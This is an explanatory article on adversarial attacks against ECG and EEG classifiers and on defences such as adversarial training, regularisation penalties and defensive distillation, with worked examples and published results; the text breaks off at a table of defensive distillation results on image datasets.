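# Adversarial training and defensive distillation for ECG and EEG classifiers, and what they cost to run

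## Signal classifiers and the attacks they face

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, and an electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's through electrodes on the scalp. Doctors use ECGs to find disorders of heart rhythm and EEGs to diagnose seizures. Engineers also use EEGs in brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands for a speller or a wheelchair. Monitoring in intensive care can run for days or weeks. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* that watches and wristbands now collect ECGs from millions of people. This is too much data to label by hand, so neural networks label a growing share of it.

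A small, carefully computed change to a recording can often make these networks give a wrong label, even though the trace still looks ordinary to a doctor. Researchers call the altered recording an adversarial example. Adversarial training and defensive distillation are two ways of training a network so that such changes cause fewer errors. Adversarial training uses attacked signals as training data. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of the first. Either method can lengthen training, reduce accuracy on ordinary signals, or slow each prediction. A method that multiplies training time may leave prediction time unchanged, so a judgement about whether robustness is practical in a clinic has to consider the two separately.

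### From recording to label

A computer stores an ECG as a list of voltages measured at regular intervals. Much of the research on attacks uses the public training set of the 2017 PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge. It holds 8,528 recordings, each from a single pair of electrodes (a "single lead") and lasting from 9 seconds to about a minute, at 300 samples per second according to *Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification* (2022). The labels are normal rhythm (5,076 recordings), atrial fibrillation (758), other rhythms (2,415) and noise (279). Atrial fibrillation is an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers that raises the risk of stroke.

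A network usually needs inputs of a fixed length, so researchers cut the recordings into windows. *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training* (Shao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) uses the first 9,000 samples (30 seconds) and pads shorter recordings with zeros on both sides. Other systems find the heartbeats and classify them one at a time. EEG windows have several channels, one per electrode, and often start at an event, such as the appearance of a stimulus. For example, one common kind of brain-computer interface detects a rise in voltage about 300 milliseconds after the user sees a rare stimulus.

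The usual classifier is a one-dimensional convolutional network. Its first layer has many short filters, each a list of learned weights. The layer slides each filter along the signal, multiplies the weights by the samples underneath, and adds up the products. This produces a new series with high values wherever the signal resembles the filter. Later layers repeat the operation on these outputs, so they respond to longer patterns, such as the spacing between beats. Networks for EEG also combine signals from different electrodes. The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

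### Loss, gradient and budget

The loss measures a network's error during training. For a classifier, it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training software computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

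An attacker can use the same method but keep the weights fixed and compute the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, written $\nabla_x L(f(x), y)$ for a network $f$, a signal $x$ and its true label $y$. This gradient contains one number per sample of the signal. A positive number means that raising the voltage at that instant raises the loss, and a negative number means that lowering it does. Computing the gradient takes one forward pass, which produces the network's output, and one backward pass, which produces the gradient itself.

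The perturbation budget, epsilon ($\epsilon$), limits how much an attacker may change a signal, and is usually the largest change allowed to any one sample. Without a limit, anyone could fool a classifier by replacing the whole signal. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked signals that the classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a stated attack at a stated budget. A robust accuracy figure means very little if either the attack or the budget is missing. Some studies instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of initially correct signals whose label changes under attack. A success rate of 50% against a network with 90% clean accuracy leaves a robust accuracy of about 45%.

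It also matters which model the attacker computes the perturbation on:

- In a direct attack he uses the defended model itself, so he needs its weights. Wu and colleagues treat this "white-box" case as the most damaging, and suggest it fits an insider or a designer who is testing the worst case.
- In a transferred attack he uses some other model, usually an undefended one, and applies the result to the target. This works surprisingly often when both models do the same task.
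- In a black-box attack he sees only the target's outputs. He can query it many times, train a substitute on the answers and transfer an attack from there. He can also skip gradients altogether. The boundary attack, which Shao and colleagues include in their tests, starts from a signal of the class that the attacker wants and moves it towards the victim's signal while the label holds.
- An adaptive attack is a direct attack that the attacker designs around the workings of the particular defence.

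The preprint *Beyond Input Stability* tests a transferred attack on a random forest, which classifies by a vote among many decision trees and has no useful gradient for an attacker to follow. The forest detected 96.2% of the arrhythmias in clean heartbeats from the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, but 45.3% after an attack computed on a substitute model. Hiding the gradient therefore does not by itself protect a classifier, which matters for defensive distillation.

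### One signed step

The simplest gradient-based attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). In the notation of Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, it is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry in the gradient. Every sample with a nonzero gradient then moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

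A small example shows why this is so effective. A linear classifier multiplies each of 300 samples, one second of ECG, by a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02 and adds up the results. A positive total means atrial fibrillation and a negative total means normal. Suppose a recording has a total of 0.25, so the classifier labels it atrial fibrillation. An attacker then lowers every sample that has a positive weight by 0.05 and raises every sample that has a negative weight by 0.05. Each change lowers the total by 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, so all 300 lower it by 0.30, to −0.05, and the label changes to normal.

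If the main spike of each heartbeat has a height of 1, no sample has moved by more than a twentieth of that. Random noise of the same size would have almost no effect, because with 300 random signs the individual shifts mostly cancel. The total typically moves by about 0.017 (0.001 times the square root of 300), about a fourteenth of what is needed to change the label. This is why a classifier can cope well with ordinary sensor noise and still fail under attack. The attacker's advantage also grows with the length of the window. With weights of the same size, 9,000 samples would allow a shift of 9 instead of 0.30.

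### Many small steps

For a linear classifier one signed step is the best possible attack, because the gradient is the same everywhere. A deep network's gradient changes as the signal moves, so one large step can overshoot or go the wrong way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one. Starting from $x'_0 = x$,

$$x'_i = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x'_{i-1} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x'_{i-1}), y))\}.$$

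The clipping operation moves any sample that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to the limit. The limit applies to the distance from the original signal, not from the previous step, because otherwise the perturbation could grow without bound. FGSM requires one forward and one backward pass per signal, and PGD requires one of each per step. Training on the attacked signals repeats this computation at every update.

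PGD is a standard attack on image classifiers, but on an ECG it leaves artifacts that the heart does not produce. Each step moves every sample up or down by exactly $\alpha$, regardless of how the neighbouring samples move. After enough steps, the perturbation reaches its upper or lower limit at many samples and jumps between the two like a square wave.

The same changes would be harder to notice in an image than in a plotted signal. In *ECGadv*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) drew two nearly identical arrays both as grey-scale strips and as line curves, and the difference was far more visible in the curves. People look at the shape of a line, and limiting how much each sample can change does little to preserve that shape.

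### Smoothing the perturbation

Smooth adversarial perturbation (SAP) is the answer that Han and colleagues worked out for this problem. They introduce an adjustable perturbation $\theta$, with one value per sample, and never add it to the signal directly. They first replace each value by a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The weights follow a bell-shaped Gaussian curve, or kernel, so near neighbours count for more than distant ones. The attack averages the results of several kernels:

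$$x_{\text{SAP}} = x + \frac{G_1 * \theta + G_2 * \theta + \dots + G_5 * \theta}{5}.$$

Here $G_1$ to $G_5$ are the five kernels the team used, and $*$ is convolution, a sliding weighted average. The kernels have widths of 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 samples and standard deviations of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10. At 300 samples per second, the widest covers about 63 milliseconds.

SAP takes signed gradient steps on $\theta$ with the smoothing already inside the formula, so each step changes $\theta$ to make its smoothed version more harmful. Smoothing a finished PGD perturbation would instead average away many of its jumps, and perhaps its effect. Han and colleagues began with 20 steps of ordinary PGD and then took 40 steps on $\theta$, with a step size of 1 and a budget of 10 on the scale of the network's input, for a total of 60 gradient computations per recording.

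SAP is a more constrained attack than PGD. A weighted average of numbers between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$ also lies between those limits, so every SAP perturbation is also available to PGD at the same budget, along with jagged ones that SAP excludes. A network that withstood every perturbation within the budget would therefore withstand SAP, but one that withstands SAP might still be fooled by a rougher perturbation. In the linear example, SAP would fail completely if the weights alternated in sign from one sample to the next, because the smoothing would cancel the changes. SAP can only succeed against a network that also responds to slower patterns.

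Chen and colleagues used a different method to produce smooth perturbations. Their attack sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, and searches for one that produces the chosen label while keeping the variance of the differences between its neighbouring values low. A constant offset scores zero on this measure because it shifts the whole trace without altering its shape. They report success in 99.9% of attempts, but this rate is not comparable with rates measured under a fixed limit, because their attack can use a larger perturbation when a smaller one fails.

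### The study in *Nature Medicine*

Han and colleagues used SAP in the best-known demonstration on ECGs, *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (*Nature Medicine*, 2020). They trained a 13-layer convolutional network on 90% of the PhysioNet recordings and kept 10%, about 850, for testing. Its clean accuracy averaged 88% across the three rhythm classes, close to the best systems of the time. They then attacked the test recordings directly, with full access to the network. They tried to get atrial fibrillation classified as "normal", the error most likely to leave a patient untreated, and the other classes given any wrong label.

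The attack changed the label of 74% of the recordings that the network had classified correctly. If clean accuracy over the whole test set was also near 88%, robust accuracy was roughly 23%. Medical Xpress (2020) misreported this result, writing that the system had mistaken normal ECGs for atrial fibrillation in 74% of cases. The figure covers changes from any correct label to any wrong one.

Two clinicians, one of them a specialist in cardiac electrophysiology, compared 250 pairs of original and attacked signals. On average, they assigned both signals to the same diagnostic class in 246.5 pairs. The perturbations had therefore not changed the medical content, and the network's new answers were errors. The clinicians also tried to identify the attacked signal in 100 pairs for each attack method, and were right 95% of the time for PGD and 62% for SAP.

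The electrophysiologist scored 65% and the other clinician 59%, while guessing would give about 50%. This suggests that SAP leaves a faint trace that a suspicious expert can sometimes detect by comparing with the original, so the preprint's word "indistinguishable" is a little too strong. Two readers is a very small sample, but the comparison with PGD still looks solid because the gap between 95% and 62% is so wide.

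Han and colleagues also tested whether these errors were rare accidents. They made 1,000 variants of an attacked recording by adding random noise, then smoothing and clipping the result, and the network misclassified all of them. It also misclassified hybrids that joined the left part of one variant to the right part of another, and new smooth signals drawn at random from the band that the variants covered. Across the test set, noise of this kind could still produce adversarial examples for 87.6% of the recordings where the attack had worked. An attacker therefore does not need to produce one exact waveform. The team attributes the clinicians' steadiness to their reliance on coarse features, such as the interval between beats and the shape of particular waves, which small perturbations hardly change.

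### Who could alter a signal

All of this assumes that someone has access to the signal between the patient's body and the classifier. The most commonly cited motive is money. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) cite an estimate that put American medical fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011, and note that some providers already choose billing codes to maximize payment. They expect insurers to require confirmation by an algorithm before they pay for certain diagnoses. A doctor or hospital that submits the data could then alter it first, without breaking into any system. Their experiments used medical images, but their argument about incentives also applies to ECGs. Chen and colleagues give the example of a cardiologist who alters patients' ECGs to get past an insurer's checks.

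Chen and colleagues argue that an insurer could catch a cheat who submits a recording from someone who really has the disease instead of altering the patient's own. An ECG is nearly as individual as a fingerprint, they say, so the insurer could compare the recording with the patient's earlier ones. A small perturbation to the patient's own ECG leaves those individual features in place.

Other attackers would need access to the equipment. Chen and colleagues describe a hacker who intercepts recordings sent from a wearable patch or home monitor to a classifier in the cloud, and another who uses electromagnetic interference to inject a signal into the sensor. They lacked the equipment to test the interference, so they simulated it, and the simulated attack had a success rate of 99.64%.

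Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, did build the hardware, and got much weaker results. Their device added short precomputed waveforms to the live ECG of a healthy volunteer, 40 times in each two-minute trial, to make a beat-by-beat classifier report premature beats. In simulation, the waveforms had worked 65.4% of the time for one type of premature beat and 56.2% for the other. On the real signal, they produced about five and three extra false beats per trial, respectively, or roughly 12% and 8% of the injections. Without any attack, the classifier already reported about 12 false premature beats per trial. The waveforms were also large enough to have made a specialist suspicious of the trace. Ono and colleagues concluded that the most likely attacker is a member of hospital staff with access to the device and inside knowledge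 of the classifier. Patients have physical access to the device but seldom know the model, and manufacturers could hide such a circuit in the product.

Attackers can feed a false signal into a consumer device. In *Broken Hearted*, researchers injected ECG signals into the Nymi Band, a wristband that identifies its wearer by heartbeat, and fooled it in 81% of cases when they had recordings from the band itself. But they used a whole heartbeat signal to impersonate the wearer, which is a different task from changing a diagnosis with a hidden perturbation.

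According to Medical Xpress, the researchers who ran the ECG study thought a hacker would struggle to repeat their work on a real device, because it requires direct access. Lior Jankelson, the senior author, was more concerned about millions of wearables whose output no person checks. He told Healio, in *Safety, reliability crucial in AI development for ECG readings* (2020), that a human expert should still review every ECG behind a medical decision. Such review would stop crude attacks like the one Ono and colleagues built. It would also limit the harm from smooth attacks, since clinicians in the ECG study still recognised the right rhythm in nearly every attacked trace.

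None of these papers documents a real attack on a classifier in clinical use, and no confirmed case has turned up elsewhere. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, a 2019 review, called the threat "somewhat theoretical at present". But the lack of reports is limited reassurance, because a successful smooth attack leaves a normal-looking trace with a wrong label. A hospital that found one would have little reason to suspect more than an ordinary software error.

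## How adversarial training works

Adversarial training lowers a classifier's loss on altered copies of the recordings, rather than on the originals as ordinary training does. The training software makes these copies by attacking the classifier while it is still learning. Earlier attacks took too long to run inside a training loop, so Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the method practical with FGSM, the one-step attack.

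### The objective

Most later work follows Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who put the aim into one formula:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} L(f_w(x+\delta), y)\right].$$

In the inner maximization, the network's weights $w$ are fixed, and the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most without changing any sample of the signal by more than $\epsilon$. The trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average over all signals $x$ and labels $y$.

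If the worst-case loss on a signal is low enough, no perturbation within the budget can change its label. But finding the exact worst case is impractical for a large network, so training uses PGD, which finds a high loss but perhaps not the highest. To check how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several handwritten-digit images and small photographs, and the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better. Some of the ECG results below do not fit that conjecture.

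### One training step

With PGD as the inner attack, training repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of signals with their labels. Shao and colleagues use 16 ECG recordings at a time.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack every signal in the batch.
3. Run the network on the attacked signals and compute the loss against the original labels. These labels stay valid as long as the budget is too small to change the diagnosis.
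4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and change the weights slightly to lower it.

The software then discards the perturbations and attacks the next batch using the updated weights.

The fourth step treats each perturbation as a constant, although the attack would have found a different one with different weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the perturbation is the worst possible one. A small weight update that lowers the loss at that perturbation then also lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly here, since common networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD only approximates the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily during training.

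The attack has to run again at every weight update, because a perturbation that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones. The MathWorks tutorial *Improve Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Network for ECG Signal Classification* instead attacks a trained classifier only once, with FGSM, adds the signals that fooled it to the training data, and trains for another 40 epochs (passes through the data). Accuracy on those signals rises from 0% to 92%. But it starts at 0% because the set contains only signals the old network got wrong, and the 92% is measured on signals the new network trained on. The new network's accuracy under a fresh attack could be much lower.

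### Mixing attacked and clean signals

The formula above trains on attacked signals only. ECG studies usually mix them with clean ones:

$$L_{\text{mix}} = c\,L(f_w(x_{\text{adv}}), y) + (1-c)\,L(f_w(x), y).$$

Setting $c = 1$ gives the objective of Mądry and colleagues, and $c = 0$ gives ordinary training. Shao and colleagues use $c = 0.5$ because training only on attacked signals leaves out the originals, which make up most of the signals the network will classify in use. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used equal weights on images. They said this was their first guess and worked well enough that they didn't try others.

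Some researchers also choose which signals to attack. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) concerns children with congenital heart disease, for whom training data are scarce. Its method selects recordings near the decision boundary, where the network's predicted class changes, and trains the network on them and their attacked copies.

### What training does to the weights

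The linear classifier from the previous section has 300 weights of +0.02 or −0.02, and it gives a recording of atrial fibrillation a total of 0.25. For any linear classifier, the worst perturbation lowers the score of the correct class by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Here $\epsilon$ is 0.05 and the absolute weights sum to 6, so the total falls by 0.30, to −0.05.

With two classes, the softmax turns a total $s$ into the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$ of atrial fibrillation. The loss on the clean recording is then $\log(1+e^{-0.25})$, about 0.58, and on the attacked recording it is $\log(1+e^{0.05})$, about 0.72. In general, with $y = +1$ for atrial fibrillation and $y = -1$ for normal, the loss under the worst perturbation is

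$$\log\left(1+\exp\left(\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| - y s\right)\right).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this result, although the version they printed is correct only for $y = +1$.

Differentiating the formula shows that the budget shrinks every weight towards zero with strength $\epsilon$. But the recording makes a weight grow with a strength equal to the voltage at that sample, counted as positive when it supports the correct label. On average, a weight therefore stays nonzero only if its sample supports the label by more than $\epsilon$.

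Suppose that 100 of the 300 samples produce the whole total, each with a voltage of 0.125 in favour of atrial fibrillation, and that the contributions of the other 200 cancel out. Training shrinks the weights on those 200 samples. Once they reach zero, the clean total is still 0.25, but the sum of the absolute weights has fallen from 6 to 2. The worst perturbation then lowers the total by only 0.10, to 0.15, so the label stays correct and the loss under attack drops to about 0.62.

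This resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of the absolute weights to the loss. Weight decay shrinks the weights with the same strength however confident the classifier is. In adversarial training the sum is inside the logarithm, so its effect fades as the margin grows. It acts at about 51% of full strength on the attacked recording above, and would act at about 1% if the clean total were 5. Goodfellow and colleagues found that even a very small L1 penalty stopped a digit classifier from fitting its data, while adversarial training at a large budget worked well. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) instead concludes, from an analysis of linear models, that weight decay is the sounder method, although the two complement each other when perturbations are small.

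### Choices particular to body signals

Researchers must choose which attack to train an ECG or EEG classifier on. Shao and colleagues chose SAP, the smoothed attack, with five ordinary PGD steps followed by five smoothed ones. They kept only the final perturbation because the intermediate ones are rougher. SAP suits settings where a clinician looks at the trace. Most recordings from a watch go unchecked, so an attacker there could also use a small, jagged PGD perturbation.

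Papers do not always give a unit for the perturbation budget. Han and colleagues set theirs to 10 with no unit, but they probably meant microvolts, because the main spike of a heartbeat is only about a millivolt high and a change of 10 millivolts would be roughly ten times larger. Jia and Liao (2025), in *SCAR*, also give 10 microvolts as a standard limit for a change that nobody would notice. They found this limit too tight for a universal perturbation, a single waveform meant to fool the classifier on every patient, because heartbeats differ so much between people.

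Other studies set the budget relative to the signal. *Enhance CNN Robustness Against Noises for Classification of 12-Lead ECG* (Ma and Liang, 2020) divides each lead by its largest absolute value before the attack, so a budget of 0.01 means 1% of that lead's highest peak. That is 20 microvolts in a lead that peaks at 2 millivolts and 5 microvolts in one that peaks at half a millivolt. The budget can also be a fraction of the signal's standard deviation, which suits EEG because amplitudes vary a lot between people and electrodes. Comparing these budgets requires converting them to the same unit.

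Most systems filter and rescale a signal before classifying it, and adversarial training can perturb the signal before or after these steps. Perturbing it afterward may introduce changes that an attacker at the electrode could never deliver, because the filter would remove them. Attacking the raw signal is more realistic but requires computing gradients through the preprocessing as well as the classifier. Computing these gradients is easy for a filter but hard for a step such as finding heartbeats. *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT)* (2024), a method for brain-computer interfaces, first aligns EEG signals to reduce the differences between their sources, then runs adversarial training on the aligned signals.

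### Random noise and domain-adversarial training

Training on signals with added random noise does little to protect a classifier against attacks, although it is a common way to prepare one for poor electrodes. In the linear example, random changes barely move the total, so the loss stays near 0.58 and training barely changes the weights. When Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, a network with no defence misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. Networks trained with two kinds of random noise of the same size misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%, and an adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9%.

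Domain-adversarial training is a different method with a similar name. A second network learns to predict which person, session or hospital a recording came from, using the features that the classifier extracts. Training then adjusts the features until this prediction fails, so that the classifier works better on new people. The method does not perturb the signals, so there is no particular reason to expect the classifier to resist attacks.

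### Penalties on sensitivity

A third alternative penalises the network for reacting strongly to changes in its input. Instead of running an attack during training, the software computes the derivatives of the logits with respect to the signal and adds a penalty to the loss when they are large.

Jacobian regularisation computes its penalty by squaring the derivative of every logit with respect to every sample, adding up the squares and taking the square root. A coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the linear example, which has only one score, the penalty before applying $\lambda$ is $\sqrt{300 \times 0.02^2}$, about 0.35. It falls to 0.20 once the 200 unneeded weights are gone.

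Noise-to-signal-ratio (NSR) regularisation comes from Ma and Liang (2020), in *Improve Robustness of DNN for ECG Signal Classification*. It relies on the fact that a network built from the usual ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, behaves exactly like a linear classifier in a small region around each recording. If $w_y$ holds the local weights for the correct class and $z_y$ is its logit, then the worst perturbation changes the logit, relative to its size, by about

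$$R = \frac{\epsilon \sum_i |w_{y,i}|}{|z_y|}.$$

The training loss includes a term $\beta \log(1+R)$ for every signal the network classifies correctly, where $\beta$ sets the term's strength. The attack can change the sign of the score when $R$ is above 1. In the linear example, $R$ is 0.30/0.25 = 1.2, and removing the unneeded weights lowers it to 0.4.

The ratio has an advantage over the Jacobian penalty, which can fall without making the network harder to attack. Halving every weight in the linear example halves the Jacobian penalty, but it also halves the total, so the same attack still changes the label and $R$ stays at 1.2. Both penalties measure the network only at the recording itself, so they can miss large derivatives a short distance away that PGD would find.

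### Ma and Liang's comparison

Ma and Liang (2021), in *A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared both penalties with adversarial training on two public ECG datasets. They trained an 8-layer fully connected network and a 30-layer convolutional network on MIT-BIH, which contains single heartbeats of 187 values each, in five classes. They trained one convolutional network on CPSC2018, which contains 12-lead recordings in nine classes, with 5,905 for training and 450 for testing.

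For adversarial training, Ma and Liang used the mixed loss with $c = 0.5$ and PGD with 10 steps on heartbeats and 20 on the 12-lead recordings. They tested every network with direct PGD and SAP attacks of 100 steps, and separately with random noise. The signals had a maximum of 1, and the attack budgets went up to 0.3 for heartbeats and 0.1 for 12-lead recordings, although they judged the change too visible above 0.1 and 0.01 respectively. For each method, they kept the setting with the best balance of clean and robust accuracy on separate validation data. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test signals and under both attacks, at a budget of 0.1 for heartbeats and 0.01 for 12-lead recordings.

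| Data and network | Training | Clean | PGD | SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats, fully connected | Ordinary | 92 | 0 | 2 |
| | Adversarial | 91 | 57 | 24 |
| | Jacobian | 87 | 38 | 50 |
| | NSR | 90 | 73 | 81 |
| Heartbeats, convolutional | Ordinary | 94 | 0 | 2 |
| | Adversarial | 91 | 65 | 74 |
| | Jacobian | 89 | 50 | 64 |
| | NSR | 93 | 72 | 85 |
| 12-lead, convolutional | Ordinary | 80 | 0 | 55 |
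| | Adversarial | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| | Jacobian | 82 | 67 | 81 |
| | NSR | 83 | 67 | 82 |

All three methods help substantially, and the NSR penalty ranks or ties for first in every column of results under attack. However, its lead is less certain than it looks, for several reasons.

Ma and Liang trained on a weaker attack than they tested with because they lacked the computing power to train with 100 steps and thought it would be cheating to use the same settings for both. But the min-max objective requires training on the strongest attack that the available computing power allows, so this choice put adversarial training at a disadvantage. On the 12-lead data, it trailed by only 17 of 450 recordings under PGD, which could easily be chance.

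The validation results used to choose the settings were also noisy. The 12-lead validation set had 45 recordings, five per class. Clean accuracy on it was 73% at $\beta = 0.9$, 93% at 1.0 and 67% at 1.1. A real effect of $\beta$ is unlikely to rise and fall so sharply, and Ma and Liang report only one figure per setting.

PGD may also underestimate how vulnerable the NSR networks are. In the first NSR paper, Ma and Liang report that a fully connected network with the penalty kept 69% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 61% under 100, but only about 51% under SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs. SPSA ran on a smaller set of heartbeats, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, an attacker who sees only outputs should not do better than one who has the weights. When that happens, the usual explanation is that the network's gradients are a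 poor guide for the direct attack.

Shao and colleagues got the opposite ranking on the PhysioNet recordings. Under a direct SAP attack, accuracy was 80% with adversarial training, 73% with the NSR penalty and 42% with the Jacobian penalty. But their adversarial training used the same attack, and they took both penalty strengths from the 12-lead study, where the signals had a different scale. Each study's setup favoured the method that came out ahead, so it is still unclear whether penalties or adversarial training protect an ECG classifier better.

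A later result on the same two collections is even harder to interpret. Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification*, changed the network's design and used a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to signals the network misclassifies. Their summary score under PGD on heartbeats is 91%, against 89% for Ma and Liang's best network. The score is the square root of clean accuracy times average accuracy over a range of budgets, which extends to 0.3 in their tests and 0.1 in Ma and Liang's. A score of 91% therefore implies an average accuracy of at least 83%, partly at budgets where Ma and Liang found the signals hardly recognisable. Either the network can classify signals that people can't recognise, or PGD missed perturbations that would have caused errors.

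### Why the protection is limited

The training objective covers only perturbations within the budget. Ma and Liang trained a 12-lead network at a budget of 0.01. Its accuracy under PGD was 64% at that budget, 22% at 0.03 and 7% at 0.05. Mądry and colleagues saw a similar sharp drop on handwritten digits just beyond their training budget.

Training at a larger perturbation budget helps only partly. A 12-lead network trained at 0.05 kept 40% accuracy at that budget but lost some clean accuracy. Ma and Liang attribute this loss to large perturbations that can move a recording across the decision boundary, to where a different label would be correct. Training on the original label then teaches the network to misclassify. Large budgets also make training unstable. On the 12-lead data, Ma and Liang had to train on clean signals alone for 10 epochs and then raise the budget gradually over the remaining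 60.

They also concluded that a network trained at one budget does well only near that budget, and poorly even at smaller ones. Under PGD at 0.05, their convolutional network trained on heartbeats at 0.3 had 14% accuracy, while the one trained at 0.1 had 83%. This cannot be a general property of the method, because every perturbation within 0.05 is also within 0.3, and a network that withstood the larger budget would withstand the smaller one. More likely, a 10-step attack was too weak at 0.3, and the network learned to resist only the perturbations it produced. Mądry and colleagues describe the same failure with FGSM at large budgets, where networks trained on it fitted its narrow set of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD.

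The adversarial training objective covers every perturbation within the budget, whatever method finds it. In practice, though, training may protect only against the attack method that produced its examples, as Han and colleagues warned. Ma and Liang's fully connected network, trained on PGD, kept 57% accuracy under PGD but 24% under SAP at the same budget. PGD could have used any of the SAP perturbations but missed them, so the network's true robust accuracy is at most 24%. The convolutional network on the same heartbeats has no such gap.

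Adversarial training can make a classifier worse at handling ordinary noise. Random noise with an amplitude of 0.05 lowered the accuracy of the undefended 12-lead network from 80% to 75%, but it lowered the accuracy of the network trained at a budget of 0.05 from 73% to 59%. The training objective also doesn't cover natural changes larger than the budget. An ECG's baseline can drift by half a millivolt as the patient breathes, which a doctor ignores when reading the trace but which is 50 times a budget of 10 microvolts.

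## How defensive distillation works and why it can mislead

Defensive distillation trains two networks in sequence, without attacking either one during training. The second network learns from the output probabilities of the first instead of the original labels. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) adapted the method from knowledge distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one to save computation. They kept both networks the same size because they wanted resistance to attack.

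*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes defensive distillation as the state of the art until a new attack defeated it within a year. It failed because its good test results came from a numerical side effect, which can also make other defences look better than they are.

### Temperature and the four steps

The method depends on a number called the temperature, $T$. The softmax normally exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the total. Defensive distillation first divides every logit $z_i$ by $T$:

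$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l(x)/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. Suppose an ECG network produces logits of 4 for atrial fibrillation, 2 for another rhythm and 0 for normal. The probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at $T = 1$, and 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 at $T = 20$. The predicted label is the same at both temperatures because the order of the probabilities doesn't change.

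The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the labelled signals, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 20.
2. Run this network on every training signal at the same temperature and record its probabilities, known as soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same design from scratch on the soft labels, again at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature of the second network to 1 and deploy it.

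The loss in the third step is $-\sum_i F_i(x) \log F^d_i(x)$, where $F$ is the first network's probability and $F^d$ the second's. With ordinary labels, only the term for the correct class remains, and training pushes the second network's probability for that class towards 1 however ambiguous the signal is. Soft labels keep some of the ambiguity. Papernot and colleagues give the example of a badly written 7, for which the first network might output 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".

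### Why it was supposed to work

Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to stop the second network from fitting its training data too tightly. They also calculated how the temperature affects the network's sensitivity to each input value $x_j$:

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{T}\, F_i \left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_l F_l\, \frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j}\right).$$

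Raising the temperature does not always make all these derivatives smaller when the logits stay fixed, although they concluded from the factor $1/T$ that it does. With two classes and a gap of 10 between the logits, the larger probability is so close to 1 at $T = 1$ that it barely responds to the input. Raising $T$ to 20 lowers that probability to 0.62 and makes it about 260 times more sensitive.

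The last step is a bigger problem because it sets $T$ back to 1, which removes the factor $1/T$. Papernot and colleagues argued that the weights would keep the lower sensitivity from training, but admitted that this needed "further formal analysis". They also pointed out that the loss in the third step is lowest when the second network reproduces the first exactly. Perfect training would therefore copy the first network's weaknesses too, so any benefit from soft labels depends on the copy being imperfect.

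### The results on images

Papernot and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their attack uses the derivatives of the network's outputs to choose a few input values to change by a large amount. It can change at most 112 values per image, whereas the ECG attacks limit the size of each change. For each of 100 images from each collection, they tried to produce all nine wrong labels. The table gives the percentage of the 900 attempts on each collection that succeeded.

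| Training | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89 | 87.89 |
| Distillation, T = 1 | 91 | 92.78 |
| Distillation, T = 5 | 24.67 | 67 |
| Distillation, T = 20 | 1.34 | 18.23 |
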